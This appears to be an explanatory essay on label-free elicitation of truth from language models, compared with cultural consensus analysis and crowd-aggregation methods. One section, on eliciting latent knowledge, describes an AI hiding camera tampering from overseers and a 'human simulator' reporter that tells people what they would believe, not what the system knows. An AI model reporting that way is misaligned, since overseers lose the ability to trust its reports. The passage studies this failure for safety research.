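# Whose consensus does label-free elicitation recover from a pretrained language model?

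## What label-free elicitation is and three things it could recover

Label-free elicitation, or unsupervised elicitation, is a family of methods for getting a language model to sort statements into true and false, or answers into better and worse, without giving it any correct answers to learn from. The methods look for labels that are consistent with one another, judged by the model's own predictions or internal states. AI safety researchers developed them for questions that people cannot judge reliably. The methods use only a model of what people have written and never check statements against the world, so a consistent set of labels might match the facts, what most people write, or what one group believes.

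### Models, labels and ways of getting an answer

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given all the tokens before it. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) writes this as a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), where xᵢ is the next token. Developers train the model on a vast collection of documents, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well how each document continues. The result is a pretrained model, or base model. To make a chat assistant, developers then post-train the model by reinforcing the responses they prefer, as *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains. Work on label-free elicitation mostly starts from the base model, which has been trained only to predict text.

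A label is the answer for an example, such as "true" for "cats are mammals". The labels for a set of questions make up its answer key. People usually supply the labels, either by writing answers or by rating a model's output.

Human supervision works badly where people are wrong. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that a model trained to imitate human text may reproduce human errors, while a model trained to earn high ratings may produce errors that raters cannot detect. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) provides some direct evidence on raters, describing evaluators who trusted fluent, well-structured answers, matched key words instead of checking the reasoning, and had difficulty spotting contradictions. If a model is better at a task than the people who would label it, training on their labels can also hold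 it back. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, expect the problem to grow as people use models in more complex domains.

The simplest way to get a judgement out of a base model is prompting, in which a researcher writes some text and looks at how the model would continue it. A zero-shot prompt contains only the task, such as a claim followed by "Is this true?", and the researcher compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. A few-shot prompt puts several solved examples before the task. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on labelled examples, so it no longer needs examples in the prompt.

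While processing a statement, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Without changing the model, a linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability that the statement is true.

Few-shot prompts, fine-tuning and probes normally need labeled examples. Label-free methods use a consistency requirement instead. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) fits a probe that assigns opposite, confident values to a statement and its negation. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others.

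### Why pretraining does not simply take a vote

A base model is trained to predict how a particular document continues, and different kinds of document continue differently. This is a reason to doubt what *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) calls the classic view, on which a model tends to produce the most frequent statement, whether or not it is true.

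An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 1,000 pages of the training text discuss whether a certain old bridge contains any nails. On 700 of them the author repeats a myth that it contains none, and on 300 the author denies it. Fifty of the pages are encyclopedia entries, and all fifty deny the myth. That leaves 950 other pages, of which 700, or 73.7%, repeat it. For a model that has learned these proportions,

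p(myth) = p(encyclopedia) × p(myth | encyclopedia) + p(other page) × p(myth | other page)
= 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 0.737 ≈ 0.70.

The same model can give very different results depending on how we prompt it and choose its answers. If the prompt doesn't indicate the kind of page, sampling gives the myth about 70% of the time, while always taking the most likely answer gives it every time. Now suppose we make the prompt look like an encyclopedia entry, which raises the probability of that kind of page from 0.05 to 0.95. The probability of the myth then falls to 0.05 × 0.737, or about 4%.

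The example is idealised in two ways. It assumes a prompt free of hints, but no real prompt is, since even a bare question followed by "true or false" resembles a quiz. It also assumes that the model reproduces the frequencies in its training text, which is a form of calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the standard pretraining objective naturally produces calibration, and notes that base models are often calibrated while post-trained models may not be.

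Andreas ran a small experiment on the same idea. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three kinds of author: one believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles, each with ten propositions and a single unnamed author, and trained a small neural network to predict them. Of the articles the network then wrote, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and 36% fitted only the author who believes everything. If the network had pooled the propositions, nearly every article would have mixed A with B. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the author type with 98% accuracy. Andreas adds that real models infer their authors less cleanly.

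Larger models also respond to cues about the source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain before its text for the first 90% of training. The finished model scored 60.9% on common-sense questions preceded by the address of a trivia site, but 53.6% when the address was that of 4chan, an imageboard known for offensive content. In a related test across ten tasks, addresses chosen to suit each task made almost no difference to a model with ordinary training. Such a model has to infer a text's source from the wording, and an address alone provides little information.

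None of this favors truth, since a model could imitate cranks as faithfully as encyclopedists. There are two reasons to think a model might still represent truth. The first is that false statements tend to appear together. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses a corpus of news articles in which pairs of event mentions from the same article were both "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. Keeping track of whether a page is reliable should therefore help a model predict the rest of it. However, the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, which is only a rough proxy for whether its author is wrong. Joshi and colleagues found a compatible result in models trained on made-up arithmetic. A probe could better predict whether an answer would be correct when some of the simulated authors were reliable on all operations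 than when each was reliable on different ones.

The other reason is that errors scatter. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false)),

where the sum runs over every wrong solution that his error generator could have produced. A model that only matched frequencies would score exactly 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, and smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution. When a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem, the share stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, and Krestnikov traces the shortfall below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. One false rule of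 a different design did lose out to the truth, at 55.6%, and he has no full explanation for it.

These are small models doing school mathematics, so the numbers may not carry over. The contrast is still worrying for elicitation. People who believe a popular myth all give the same wrong answer, so the myth looks more like the single false rule than like random error.

### The three candidates

A label-free method might recover three things. The first is the facts. The second is the corpus majority view, meaning the answer that most of the relevant training text gives or implies. The third is the view of one group, or of the character that the prompt implies, such as the encyclopedia writer above.

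A method that relies on agreement cannot by itself tell these apart. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that training a model on its own consensus can reinforce a wrong answer that was dominant at the start, because the consensus contains no independent evidence of correctness. Anthropologists who use cultural consensus theory to infer a community's answer key from agreement among its members accept this limit. They treat the key as what the group believes, which may be false.

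What can tell the candidates apart is a question on which they disagree. The table takes encyclopedia writers as the group.

| Statement | Facts | Corpus majority view | Encyclopedia writers | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals | True | True | True | None |
| The bridge contains no nails | False | True | False | Corpus majority |
| A true claim that only encyclopedias deny | True | True | False | Encyclopedia writers |
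| A true claim that almost everyone denies | True | False | False | Facts |

These four patterns are the only ones possible, apart from swapping true and false throughout. Because there are only two labels, no single statement can separate all three candidates, so a test needs statements of at least two of the last three kinds.

Most benchmarks consist largely of statements like the first. Suppose a test has 90 of those and ten like the bridge. A method that perfectly recovered the majority view would score 90%, and so would a method that recovered the facts but made ten unrelated errors. Their answers on the ten statements like the bridge could still distinguish them. A perfect score would rule out the majority view, but the method could have recovered either the facts or the encyclopedia writers' view. If all 100 statements were like the first, a perfect score would be consistent with all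 three.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a test based on this principle. The examples in the prompt are claims that are obviously true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, so "sounds true" and "is true" give the same labels. The test claims are common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, for which the labels differ. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between following truth and following plausibility, with no steady improvement, so more pretraining does not guarantee that a model will end up following truth.

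Another difficulty with the "facts" column is that researchers score a method against reference labels, the answers that a benchmark treats as correct, and most reference labels are themselves some group's consensus. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with facts "that most domain experts agree upon". In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) set the reference labels for testing on a benchmark of helpful and harmless responses by majority vote among four human labels. Arithmetic is closer to an exception, since anyone can redo the sum. Elsewhere, a high score mainly means that a method agrees with certain experts or annotators. Whether it has also found the facts depends on whether those people were right.

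### Eliciting latent knowledge

Much of this work developed around a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. Some sequences might end with a thief swapping the diamond for a fake, or tampering with the camera, while the video still shows a diamond. To predict that video correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering, which the people watching cannot see. Eliciting latent knowledge means training the system to report the tampering.

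The obvious approach is to train a "reporter", an extra output that answers questions, on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this could produce. The direct translator reports what the system's own model of the situation implies, while the human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. If people label the training cases correctly, both reporters give the same answers on those cases, so the data don't favour the direct translator. If people make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistakes.

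Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove theorems about this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it is the most probable one given the system's own picture of the world. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern the system can learn, every fully capable system that training produces simulates the evaluator. Even if the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, a training strategy that does not distinguish between equally capable systems may still produce a system that simulates the evaluator. So no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee honesty.

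Label-free methods have the advantage of removing the human evaluator, and with it the direct reward for copying human mistakes. The theorems concern training with feedback, so they do not show that label-free methods must fail. But the ambiguity remains, because more than one answer key can be coherent. In the online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, one commenter raises the most important case, a system that can tell very well what people want to hear when this differs from what it "believes to be true". A base model is already close to that case, because it was trained to predict what people would write. It also has many kinds of human to simulate, one for each kind of author in its training text, whereas the vault story has only one.

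## Cultural consensus analysis: inferring an answer key from agreement

An anthropologist who asks townspeople which illnesses are contagious will get conflicting answers, with no answer key and no obvious way to tell whom to trust. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) used only the pattern of agreement among people to jointly estimate the correct answers and how well each person knows them. Cultural consensus theory grew out of their method.

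Cultural consensus analysis rests on the idea that knowledge makes people agree. If tennis players and people who have never played answer the same questions about tennis, the players' answers should match more often, because the non-players are partly guessing. The anthropologist James Boster had found a similar pattern among the Aguaruna, who grow manioc in the Peruvian Amazon. He walked people through gardens and asked them to name the kind of manioc each plant was. Those who agreed most with other people also gave the most consistent answers when he tested them again, which suggests that they knew the names.

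### Measuring knowledge without the answers

Romney and colleagues make three assumptions about the people interviewed, whom anthropologists call informants:

- There is one answer key. Each question has a single correct answer, the same for every informant.
- Informants answer independently. Their answers resemble one another only because each person's answers resemble the key.
- The questions are equally hard. An informant has the same chance of knowing the answer to each of them.

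That chance is the informant's cultural competence, written Dᵢ for informant i. Informants who don't know an answer guess, picking each of the L possible answers equally often. The probability of a correct answer is therefore Dᵢ + (1 − Dᵢ)/L. On a test with five options per question, someone with a competence of .7 would know 70% of the answers and guess another 6% correctly, for a total of 76%.

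Two informants, i and j, can give the same answer in several ways:

| How the answers match | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both know the answer | DᵢDⱼ |
| One knows it and the other guesses it | Dᵢ(1 − Dⱼ)/L + Dⱼ(1 − Dᵢ)/L |
| Neither knows it and both make the same guess | (1 − Dᵢ)(1 − Dⱼ)/L |

Adding these up and simplifying gives

P(match) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L.

The correct answers have dropped out of the formula. A researcher can count how often the two informants agree, put that proportion, m, in place of P(match), and solve for the product of their competences:

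DᵢDⱼ = (Lm − 1)/(L − 1).

The formula corrects for guessing. On a true-false test, two people who know nothing will agree on about half the questions, and the formula converts that level of agreement to zero.

One pair of informants yields only a product, but three informants are enough to separate the competences. Take three students, A, B and C, from a 40-question true-false test that Romney and colleagues ran. A and B agreed on 27 questions, A and C on 25, and B and C on 34. After the correction, the products are .35 for A and B, .25 for A and C, and .70 for B and C. Multiplying the two products that involve A, and dividing by the one that does not, leaves A's competence squared:

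D_A² = (.35 × .25)/.70 = .125, so D_A = .35.

The same calculation gives .99 for B and .71 for C. When the researchers marked the three students against the real answers and corrected for guessing, they got .35, .80 and .80. So agreement among three people was enough to identify the weak student, although the estimate for B was too high.

A larger sample has many more pairs than people (41 students form 820 pairs), and no set of competences will fit every pair exactly. Romney and colleagues look for the set with the smallest squared errors using factor analysis, which explains a table of similarities by a few hidden quantities called factors. If the assumptions hold, competence should be the only factor. As a check, the first factor's eigenvalue, a measure of its size, should be several times the next factor's, and every informant should have a positive value on the first factor.

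### Weighing the answers

With the competences in hand, the researchers can work out the key. Suppose two informants, with competences of .8 and .2, both answer "true" to a true-false question. They are right 90% and 60% of the time. If the correct answer is "true", the probability that both would choose it is .9 × .6 = .54. If the correct answer is "false", both must have got it wrong, which has a probability of .1 × .4 = .04. Starting from even odds, Bayes' theorem gives

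P(true) = .54/(.54 + .04) = .931.

If the weaker informant had answered "false", the probability of "true" would still be .857.

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. On a true-false question, each answer multiplies the odds in its favour by (1 + D)/(1 − D), the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. This factor is 9 for a competence of .8 and 1.5 for a competence of .2. Multiplying them gives odds of 13.5 to 1, or a probability of .931, as before.

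This weighting can give a very different result from a majority vote. In an analysis of four students, the best student, with an estimated competence of .91, answered "true" to one question while the other three answered "false". The estimated probability of "true" was .4999, so the best student's answer almost exactly offset the other three. Because the odds multiply, a few informants can be enough. Romney and colleagues calculate that nine people with an average competence of .7 have at least a 95% chance of settling a true-false question correctly with 99% confidence.

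### Thirty-nine out of forty

Romney and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they knew. They turned published general-knowledge questions into 40 true-false statements and gave them to 41 students at the University of California, Irvine. They estimated each student's competence twice, once from agreement alone and once from the student's actual score. The two sets of estimates averaged .54 and .49, respectively, and correlated at .93. The first eigenvalue was 13.95 and the second 2.71, so a single factor fitted well. The inferred key matched the researchers' key on all but one statement.

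With answers from only four students, two strong and two weak, the method got 37 of the 40 questions right. All three errors came on questions where the students had split two against two. The method was right on all 28 questions where its confidence was about .99 or higher, so low confidence was a useful warning for these four students.

The full sample's one error, which came with no such warning, was on the statement that an actor named Burton had played Spartacus. Kirk Douglas played him in the 1960 film, but most of the students answered "true", perhaps because Richard Burton had starred in other films set in the ancient world. The theory assumes that people who don't know an answer guess at random, so their errors tend to cancel, but these students had made the same mistake and their errors added up. Krestnikov's small language models had similar trouble with errors that followed a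 single false rule.

No statistic computed from agreement could have caught this error. If Burton had played Spartacus and the students had filled in the same answers, the data would have been identical, so any calculation on them must give the same result whether that result is right or wrong. More students with the same misconception would only have raised the confidence in the wrong answer. The weighting could have recovered the correct answer if the most competent students had rejected Burton, but evidently too few of them did. Romney and colleagues concede that they can never fully guard against such errors and advise against putting much faith in any single answer.

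Judged strictly against history, the researchers' own key also contains errors. It counts as true that Nero was the emperor who fiddled while Rome burned, although fiddles did not exist in his time. It counts as false that Herculaneum was the city destroyed when Vesuvius erupted in AD 79, presumably because the expected answer was Pompeii, but the eruption destroyed both. The inferred key matched the researchers' key on both statements. Consensus analysis therefore made at least three historical mistakes, and the researchers counted two of them as correct because they shared the popular belief.

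### Correct according to whom

The theory uses "correct" to mean culturally correct, so none of this refutes it on its own terms. Romney and colleagues assume that informants share a common culture, "whatever the cultural reality is". *Cultural Models, Consensus Analysis, and the Social Organization of Knowledge* (Gatewood, 2012) likewise describes people who know the same "cultural truth" as converging on the same answer. The general-knowledge test was a special case in which the researchers expected the culture's answers to match the facts.

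Their field data are closer to what the theory is for. Weller had asked people in a Guatemalan town to sort 27 illnesses into contagious and non-contagious, and into those that need hot remedies and those that need cold ones. Many writers had taken the hot-cold distinction to be a shared belief across Latin America. The two sets of answers looked very different:

| | Contagion | Hot or cold remedies |
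|---|---|---|
| Informants | 24 | 23 |
| Variation explained by the first factor | .69 | .23 |
| Variation explained by the second factor | .08 | .20 |
| Informants with negative values on the first factor | 0 | 11 |

The informants shared one answer key on contagion, with an average competence of .82, but not on remedies. To check whether the town might hold two rival views on remedies, Romney and colleagues analysed the 12 informants with positive values separately, but these 12 did not share a key either (.24 against .22). They concluded that the informants had no coherent common belief about which illnesses need hot or cold remedies. Later versions of the theory allow for several answer keys in one sample, whereas the 1986 version can only reject the hypothesis of a single key.

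This check is the method's main safeguard, and it worked here, but it tests for a shared belief, which can be false. Seventeen of the 24 informants classed polio as not contagious. At the average competence of .82, each answer multiplies the odds by about 10, so a margin of ten answers gives odds of roughly ten billion to one. Romney and colleagues report a confidence above .9999 for every illness on the list. That may be reasonable as a statement about what people in the town believed, but it would be badly wrong as a medical claim, since polio spreads from person to person.

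### When informants copy one another

These odds depend heavily on the assumption that people answer independently. At a competence of .5, each independent true-false answer multiplies the odds by (1 + .5)/(1 − .5) = 3, so ten informants who agree give odds of 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. If nine of them copied the tenth, the odds are only 3 to 1, because there is only one piece of evidence. Two independent informants who agree give odds of 9 to 1, but the odds fall to 4.2 to 1 if one copies the other on half the questions.

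The one-factor check can miss copying, because copying can look just like expertise. If three people hand in the same answer sheet, they agree on every question, so their corrected matches and estimated competences all equal 1, however bad the sheet is.

Much the same happens in a larger invented sample. Suppose ten people hand in copies of one answer sheet, another ten answer independently, and the sheet and the ten independent people all have a true competence of .5. On a very long true-false test, fitting a single factor gives the copiers estimated competences of about .99 and the independent people about .30. The sample passes the check, because the first eigenvalue is nearly seven times the second and every informant has a positive value. But the method treats the copiers' agreement as evidence of competence, so they outweigh everyone else and the inferred key reproduces their sheet,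 which is right 75% of the time. A majority vote that counted the sheet once, along with the ten independent people, would be right about 97% of the time.

A lot of written text repeats other text. Newspapers reprint agency reports, websites paraphrase encyclopedias, and authors pass on stories they have read. In the invented bridge example, suppose that the 700 pages repeating the myth all trace back to one guidebook, that the 300 denying it trace back to five separate inspections, and that the guidebook and each inspection have a competence of .5. If we treat every page as independent, the odds favour the myth by 3⁴⁰⁰ to 1. If we count only the original sources, five deny the myth and one supports it, so the odds are 3⁴, or 81, to 1 that the bridge contains nails.

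Real cases fall in between, since an author who checks a story before repeating it adds some evidence. But a model trained to predict the pages learns how common each claim is among pages, and its training objective doesn't require it to count sources. Removing duplicate documents before training would remove word-for-word copies but leave the retellings. The corpus majority view may therefore count one source hundreds of times, and a label-free method that recovered that view perfectly would give the source the same excess weight.

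### Aunger's objection

Some anthropologists doubt that agreement is a good guide even to what a group believes. Aunger (1999), in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, tested the method on interviews in which 450 people from several ethnic groups in the Ituri Forest, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said which foods they avoided. He reran the analysis with changes that could easily have occurred in the field, such as leaving out the youngest people, using only some of the questions or coding the answers differently, and the inferred beliefs changed significantly. Answer keys from random samples of different sizes within a single ethnic group varied almost as much as the keys of different ethnic groups.

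Individual competence was also unstable, because it depended on who else was in the sample. The most competent people in the Ituri data were not better schooled or more intelligent than the others, and their communities did not recognise them as keepers of traditional knowledge, although earlier studies had linked competence to traits like these.

Aunger's deeper objection is that a belief is cultural if people learned it from others, however many people hold it, so agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient. People learn hot-cold ideas about food and illness from one another, and the ideas go back to Hippocrates, yet studies repeatedly find too little agreement to count as a consensus. Boster and Weller, meanwhile, asked Americans, who have no such tradition, to class foods as hot or cold. The Americans agreed with one another as much as people in a group with an explicit hot-cold system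 did, apparently by drawing on what they knew about spiciness and serving temperature. A researcher who saw only the pattern of agreement would have wrongly concluded that Americans have a hot-cold system too.

Defenders of the method respond that Aunger did not use it properly, and he grants that his resampling and recoding break some of its unwritten rules. Romney and others also argue that an aggregate of interviews is much more reliable than any single one. Gatewood argues that the analysis is useful even where it finds no consensus, because the pattern of agreement can reveal whether knowledge is uniform, concentrated among experts, divided between subgroups or random.

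These are good reasons to keep using consensus analysis to describe a sample, but they don't fully answer the Ituri result. If reasonable choices about whom and what to ask can change the key, then the key is specific to that sample and those questions, and calling it the belief of a whole people takes further argument. Similar choices arise with language models, where someone has to decide which texts to train on and which statements a method labels together.

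Boster suggested that the consensus model may work best when people agree through independent insight, without having learned the answer from each other. Aunger quotes this as an oddity and objects that such agreement isn't culture at all. He may well be right, and anthropologists are looking for what people taught one another, but independent agreement is better for a researcher who wants facts, because copied beliefs add little evidence. Researchers can't tell from a table of who agreed with whom whether people reached their answers separately or copied them.

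### Asking what other people will say

Some members of a group may have the right answer even when most are wrong. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, the economist Dražen Prelec describes some evidence as widely known and other evidence as concentrated in small groups. A majority vote favours the widely known evidence. To correct for this, *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

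Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, famous city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who answer "yes" expect nearly everyone to agree, and people who answer "no" expect to be outnumbered, so both groups predict a large "yes" vote. The actual "yes" majority is smaller than predicted, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer. When the question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, "yes" gets more votes than people predict, so the majority's correct answer stands.

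To see why this might work in general, suppose 60% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were not the capital and 90% would if it were. People know these percentages but aren't sure which case is real, so their predictions fall between the two. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual "yes" vote is 60%, below the predictions. The correct answer always gets more votes than it would if it were wrong, so predictions that mix the two cases underestimate it.

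Asking people how confident they are would be simpler, but it isn't enough. Prelec and colleagues prove this with idealised versions of the two questions, in which people reason perfectly from what they know:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the claim is true, before anyone's private evidence | 58% | 33% |
| "Yes" votes if the claim is true | 95% | 67% |
| "Yes" votes if the claim is false | 67% | 17% |
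| Actual "yes" votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are the same for both questions, but the correct answers differ, so any rule that uses only votes and confidence must fail on one of them. The predictions distinguish the two questions. A "yes" voter on Philadelphia thinks there is a two-thirds chance that 95% will vote "yes" and a one-third chance that 67% will, so they predict about 86%. A "no" voter predicts about 71%. The average prediction is 81%, well above the actual 67%.

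McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, contrast their model with cultural consensus theory. They describe consensus models as trying to recover the answer on which a group converges, while their own model allows the majority to be wrong. Their model gives a probability for each answer and can estimate people's expertise when there are several questions. It did well against other statistical models on data from seven studies.

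The simple rule also did well when Prelec and colleagues tested it on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks and whether photographs of skin lesions showed cancer. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions for which they also collected confidence ratings, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. The gain was largest on state capitals, at 48%, and much smaller on general knowledge, at 14%. In the general-knowledge study, people predicted a nearly even split on 81% of the questions, so their predictions gave the rule little information.

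The art prices illustrate why majorities fail. Most art is cheap, so someone who doesn't recognise a work will sensibly guess a low price. When shown a $100,000 artwork, the average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Although nobody had copied anyone else, they had all relied on the same background knowledge, and the vote counted it again for each person, which resembles the copying problem.

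Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule finds the answer best supported by the available evidence, provided that there are enough people and they reason ideally. That answer may still be false if the evidence is misleading. People who find prediction hard and say "50:50" push the result back towards a majority vote. Someone could also manipulate the result by predicting few votes for a favoured answer, though paying people for accurate predictions can discourage this.

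Real people can also misjudge one another in ways that the proof excludes. Suppose 5% of respondents believe a baseless fringe theory, but the average prediction is that only 2% will. The rule then selects the fringe theory because it is more popular than predicted. The rule's success on Philadelphia depends on the minority having better information, and on the majority's predictions being wrong for that reason. The rule might have corrected the Spartacus error if the Irvine students had predicted one another's answers, but only if those who chose Burton had expected more agreement than they got.

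These respondents were all people, and it is less clear where the two numbers would come from with a language model. A base model's answer to a prompt without context is already a prediction of what people would write. If the model is calibrated, the vote and the predicted vote are the same number, and no answer can be surprisingly popular. A researcher would have to prompt the model to write as many different kinds of author, and ask each one for an answer and a guess at what the others would say. In the bridge example, encyclopedia writers ought to know that most people believe the myth, while many who repeat it may never have heard anyone deny it. The rule could use that difference only if the model reproduced it.

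## Samples that hold more than one consensus

The eigenvalue check for a single answer key worked on hot and cold remedies in Guatemala. But if a sample contains two groups, each with its own key, the check will usually detect a large minority and can miss a small one.

### How a minority disappears

In this hypothetical example, 100 informants answer 20 true-false questions. They belong to two groups whose answer keys agree on 12 questions and disagree on the other eight. Everyone has a competence of .8 in their own group's key, so they give their group's answer 90% of the time.

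Two members of the same group match with probability .9² + .1² = .82, or .64 after the correction for guessing. Two people from different groups also match with probability .82 on the 12 shared questions, but with probability only .18 on the eight disputed ones. Over the whole test, they have

P(match) = (12/20 × .82) + (8/20 × .18) = .564,

which the correction reduces to .128.

What happens when a researcher fits a single key depends on the sizes of the groups:

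| | 60/40 split | 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|
| First eigenvalue | 41 | 58 |
| Second eigenvalue | 23 | 6 |
| Ratio | 1.8 | 9.5 |
| Estimated competence, larger group | .76 | .80 |
| Estimated competence, smaller group | .38 | .18 |

Researchers usually accept a single key if the first eigenvalue is more than three times the second and nobody has a negative value on the first factor. The 60/40 sample fails because its ratio is too low. The 90/10 sample passes comfortably, although a tenth of its members hold a different view on eight of the 20 questions. With these keys and competences, the test would miss a minority of up to 26 people.

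In the 90/10 sample, the inferred key matches the majority's on all 20 questions. The minority members know their own key as well as the majority know theirs, but their estimated competence is .18, as if they were mostly guessing, so their answers get very little weight. Each majority member's answer multiplies the odds in favor of that answer by 9, while each minority member's multiplies them by about 1.4. If nine-tenths of each group give their own group's answer to a disputed question, the majority alone produces odds of 9⁷² to 1 for its answer, and the minority reduces those odds by a factor of only about 18.

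The minority would get the same low score whether its members were badly confused or the only experts in the sample. In *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh*, Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues (2009) asked 149 people in a rural area 234 yes-no questions about bleeding after childbirth. The experts were 14 skilled birth attendants, such as doctors, nurses and midwives, and the rest were lay women and traditional birth attendants. The table gives the share of each group that answered "yes" to three of the questions.

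| Question | Skilled attendants | Traditional attendants | Lay women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do evil spirits cause excessive, life-threatening bleeding? | 0% | 78% | 84% |
| Does a retained placenta cause forceful bleeding? | 93% | 32% | 37% |
| If the womb fails to contract, is breastfeeding straight after delivery a treatment? | 93% | 32% | 26% |

The researchers left out the skilled attendants and fitted a single answer key to the other 135 people. The sample passed the test for a single consensus, with an eigenvalue ratio of 5.5 and no negative values. But its consensus on spirits and the placenta was wrong in a way that could delay care for a dying woman.

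If Sibley and colleagues had analysed all 149 people together, they might well still have found a single consensus. The skilled attendants made up only 9% of the sample and differed significantly from the lay women on just 20 of the 234 questions, although the test was strict and the group small, so it probably missed some real differences. In *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014) warn that an additional culture may not produce a visible second factor if it is small or if its answer key closely resembles the main one. Both conditions seem to hold here.

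Sibley and colleagues could separate the groups because they knew everyone's occupation. Without such information, a researcher can examine the agreement that a single answer key leaves unexplained. In the 90/10 example, the fitted model predicts a corrected match of .18 × .18, or about .03, between two minority members, but the actual figure is .64. *What makes partnerships work?*, a survey of beliefs about why partnerships succeed, subtracted predicted from observed agreement and found signs of subgroup beliefs within an overall consensus.

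Label-free elicitation, which normally returns one set of labels, carries the same risk. If a tenth of the writers in the training text know better than the rest, a method that looks for the most coherent labels could return the majority's answers with high confidence. Good overall coherence would not rule this out, just as the eigenvalue ratio of 9.5 did not.

### Models with several answer keys

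Anders and Batchelder extended consensus analysis to several answer keys in 2012, for true-false questions, and Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder later did the same for ratings on a continuous scale. In these models, each informant belongs to exactly one consensus cluster, and each cluster has its own key. An informant's answers depend on the key of their cluster and on how well they know it. For two informants, i and j, this implies

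correlation between i's and j's answers = (i's correlation with i's key) × (j's correlation with j's key) × (correlation between the two keys).

The invented sample follows the same pattern. Two keys that agree on 12 of 20 true-false questions have a corrected match of .2, and .8 × .8 × .2 gives the .128 found above. For two people in the same cluster, the last factor is 1, so the product reduces to the one-key formula.

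The researchers estimate the keys, the competences and the cluster memberships together, repeatedly revising each in light of the others. Once the keys are roughly right, a few questions are enough to assign a person to a cluster. Suppose an informant in the 90/10 sample gives the minority's answer to seven of the eight disputed questions. Each of these seven answers favours the minority by 9 to 1, and the eighth favours the majority by the same ratio, so the combined odds are 9⁶ to 1. Because the minority is a ninth as large as the majority, we divide by 9, which leaves odds of 59,049 to 1 that the informant belongs to the minority.

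The researcher has to choose the number of clusters. Anders and colleagues recommend fitting models with one key, two keys and so on, and generating artificial data from each. The researcher then takes the model with the fewest keys whose artificial data have eigenvalues similar to those of the real data. They tried this on simulated data from three groups of 20 people answering 30 questions. Models with one or two keys failed the check. The three-key model passed and placed all 60 people correctly, and a four-key model left its fourth cluster empty. In other simulations they recovered groups of only six people.

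They also asked 66 real people how important 30 habits were for good health, and settled on three clusters, of 39, 14 and 13 people. The largest cluster rated not smoking, exercising, and eating fruit and vegetables highest. It gave low ratings to avoiding genetically modified food and periodically "detoxifying" the body, which the two smaller clusters considered much more important. The smaller clusters disagreed about animal products, which only one of them favoured.

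Fitting one key would have hidden these differences, but finding three doesn't show which one is good health advice. Competence doesn't show this either, because it measures how closely people follow their own cluster's key. By that measure, the most competent people were the 13 who favoured animal products and opposed genetically modified food. The three-key model also scored only slightly better than a comparable two-key model. On a score that penalises poor fit and complexity, where lower is better, the three-key model got 8,996, the two-key model 9,001, and the single-key model 9,044.

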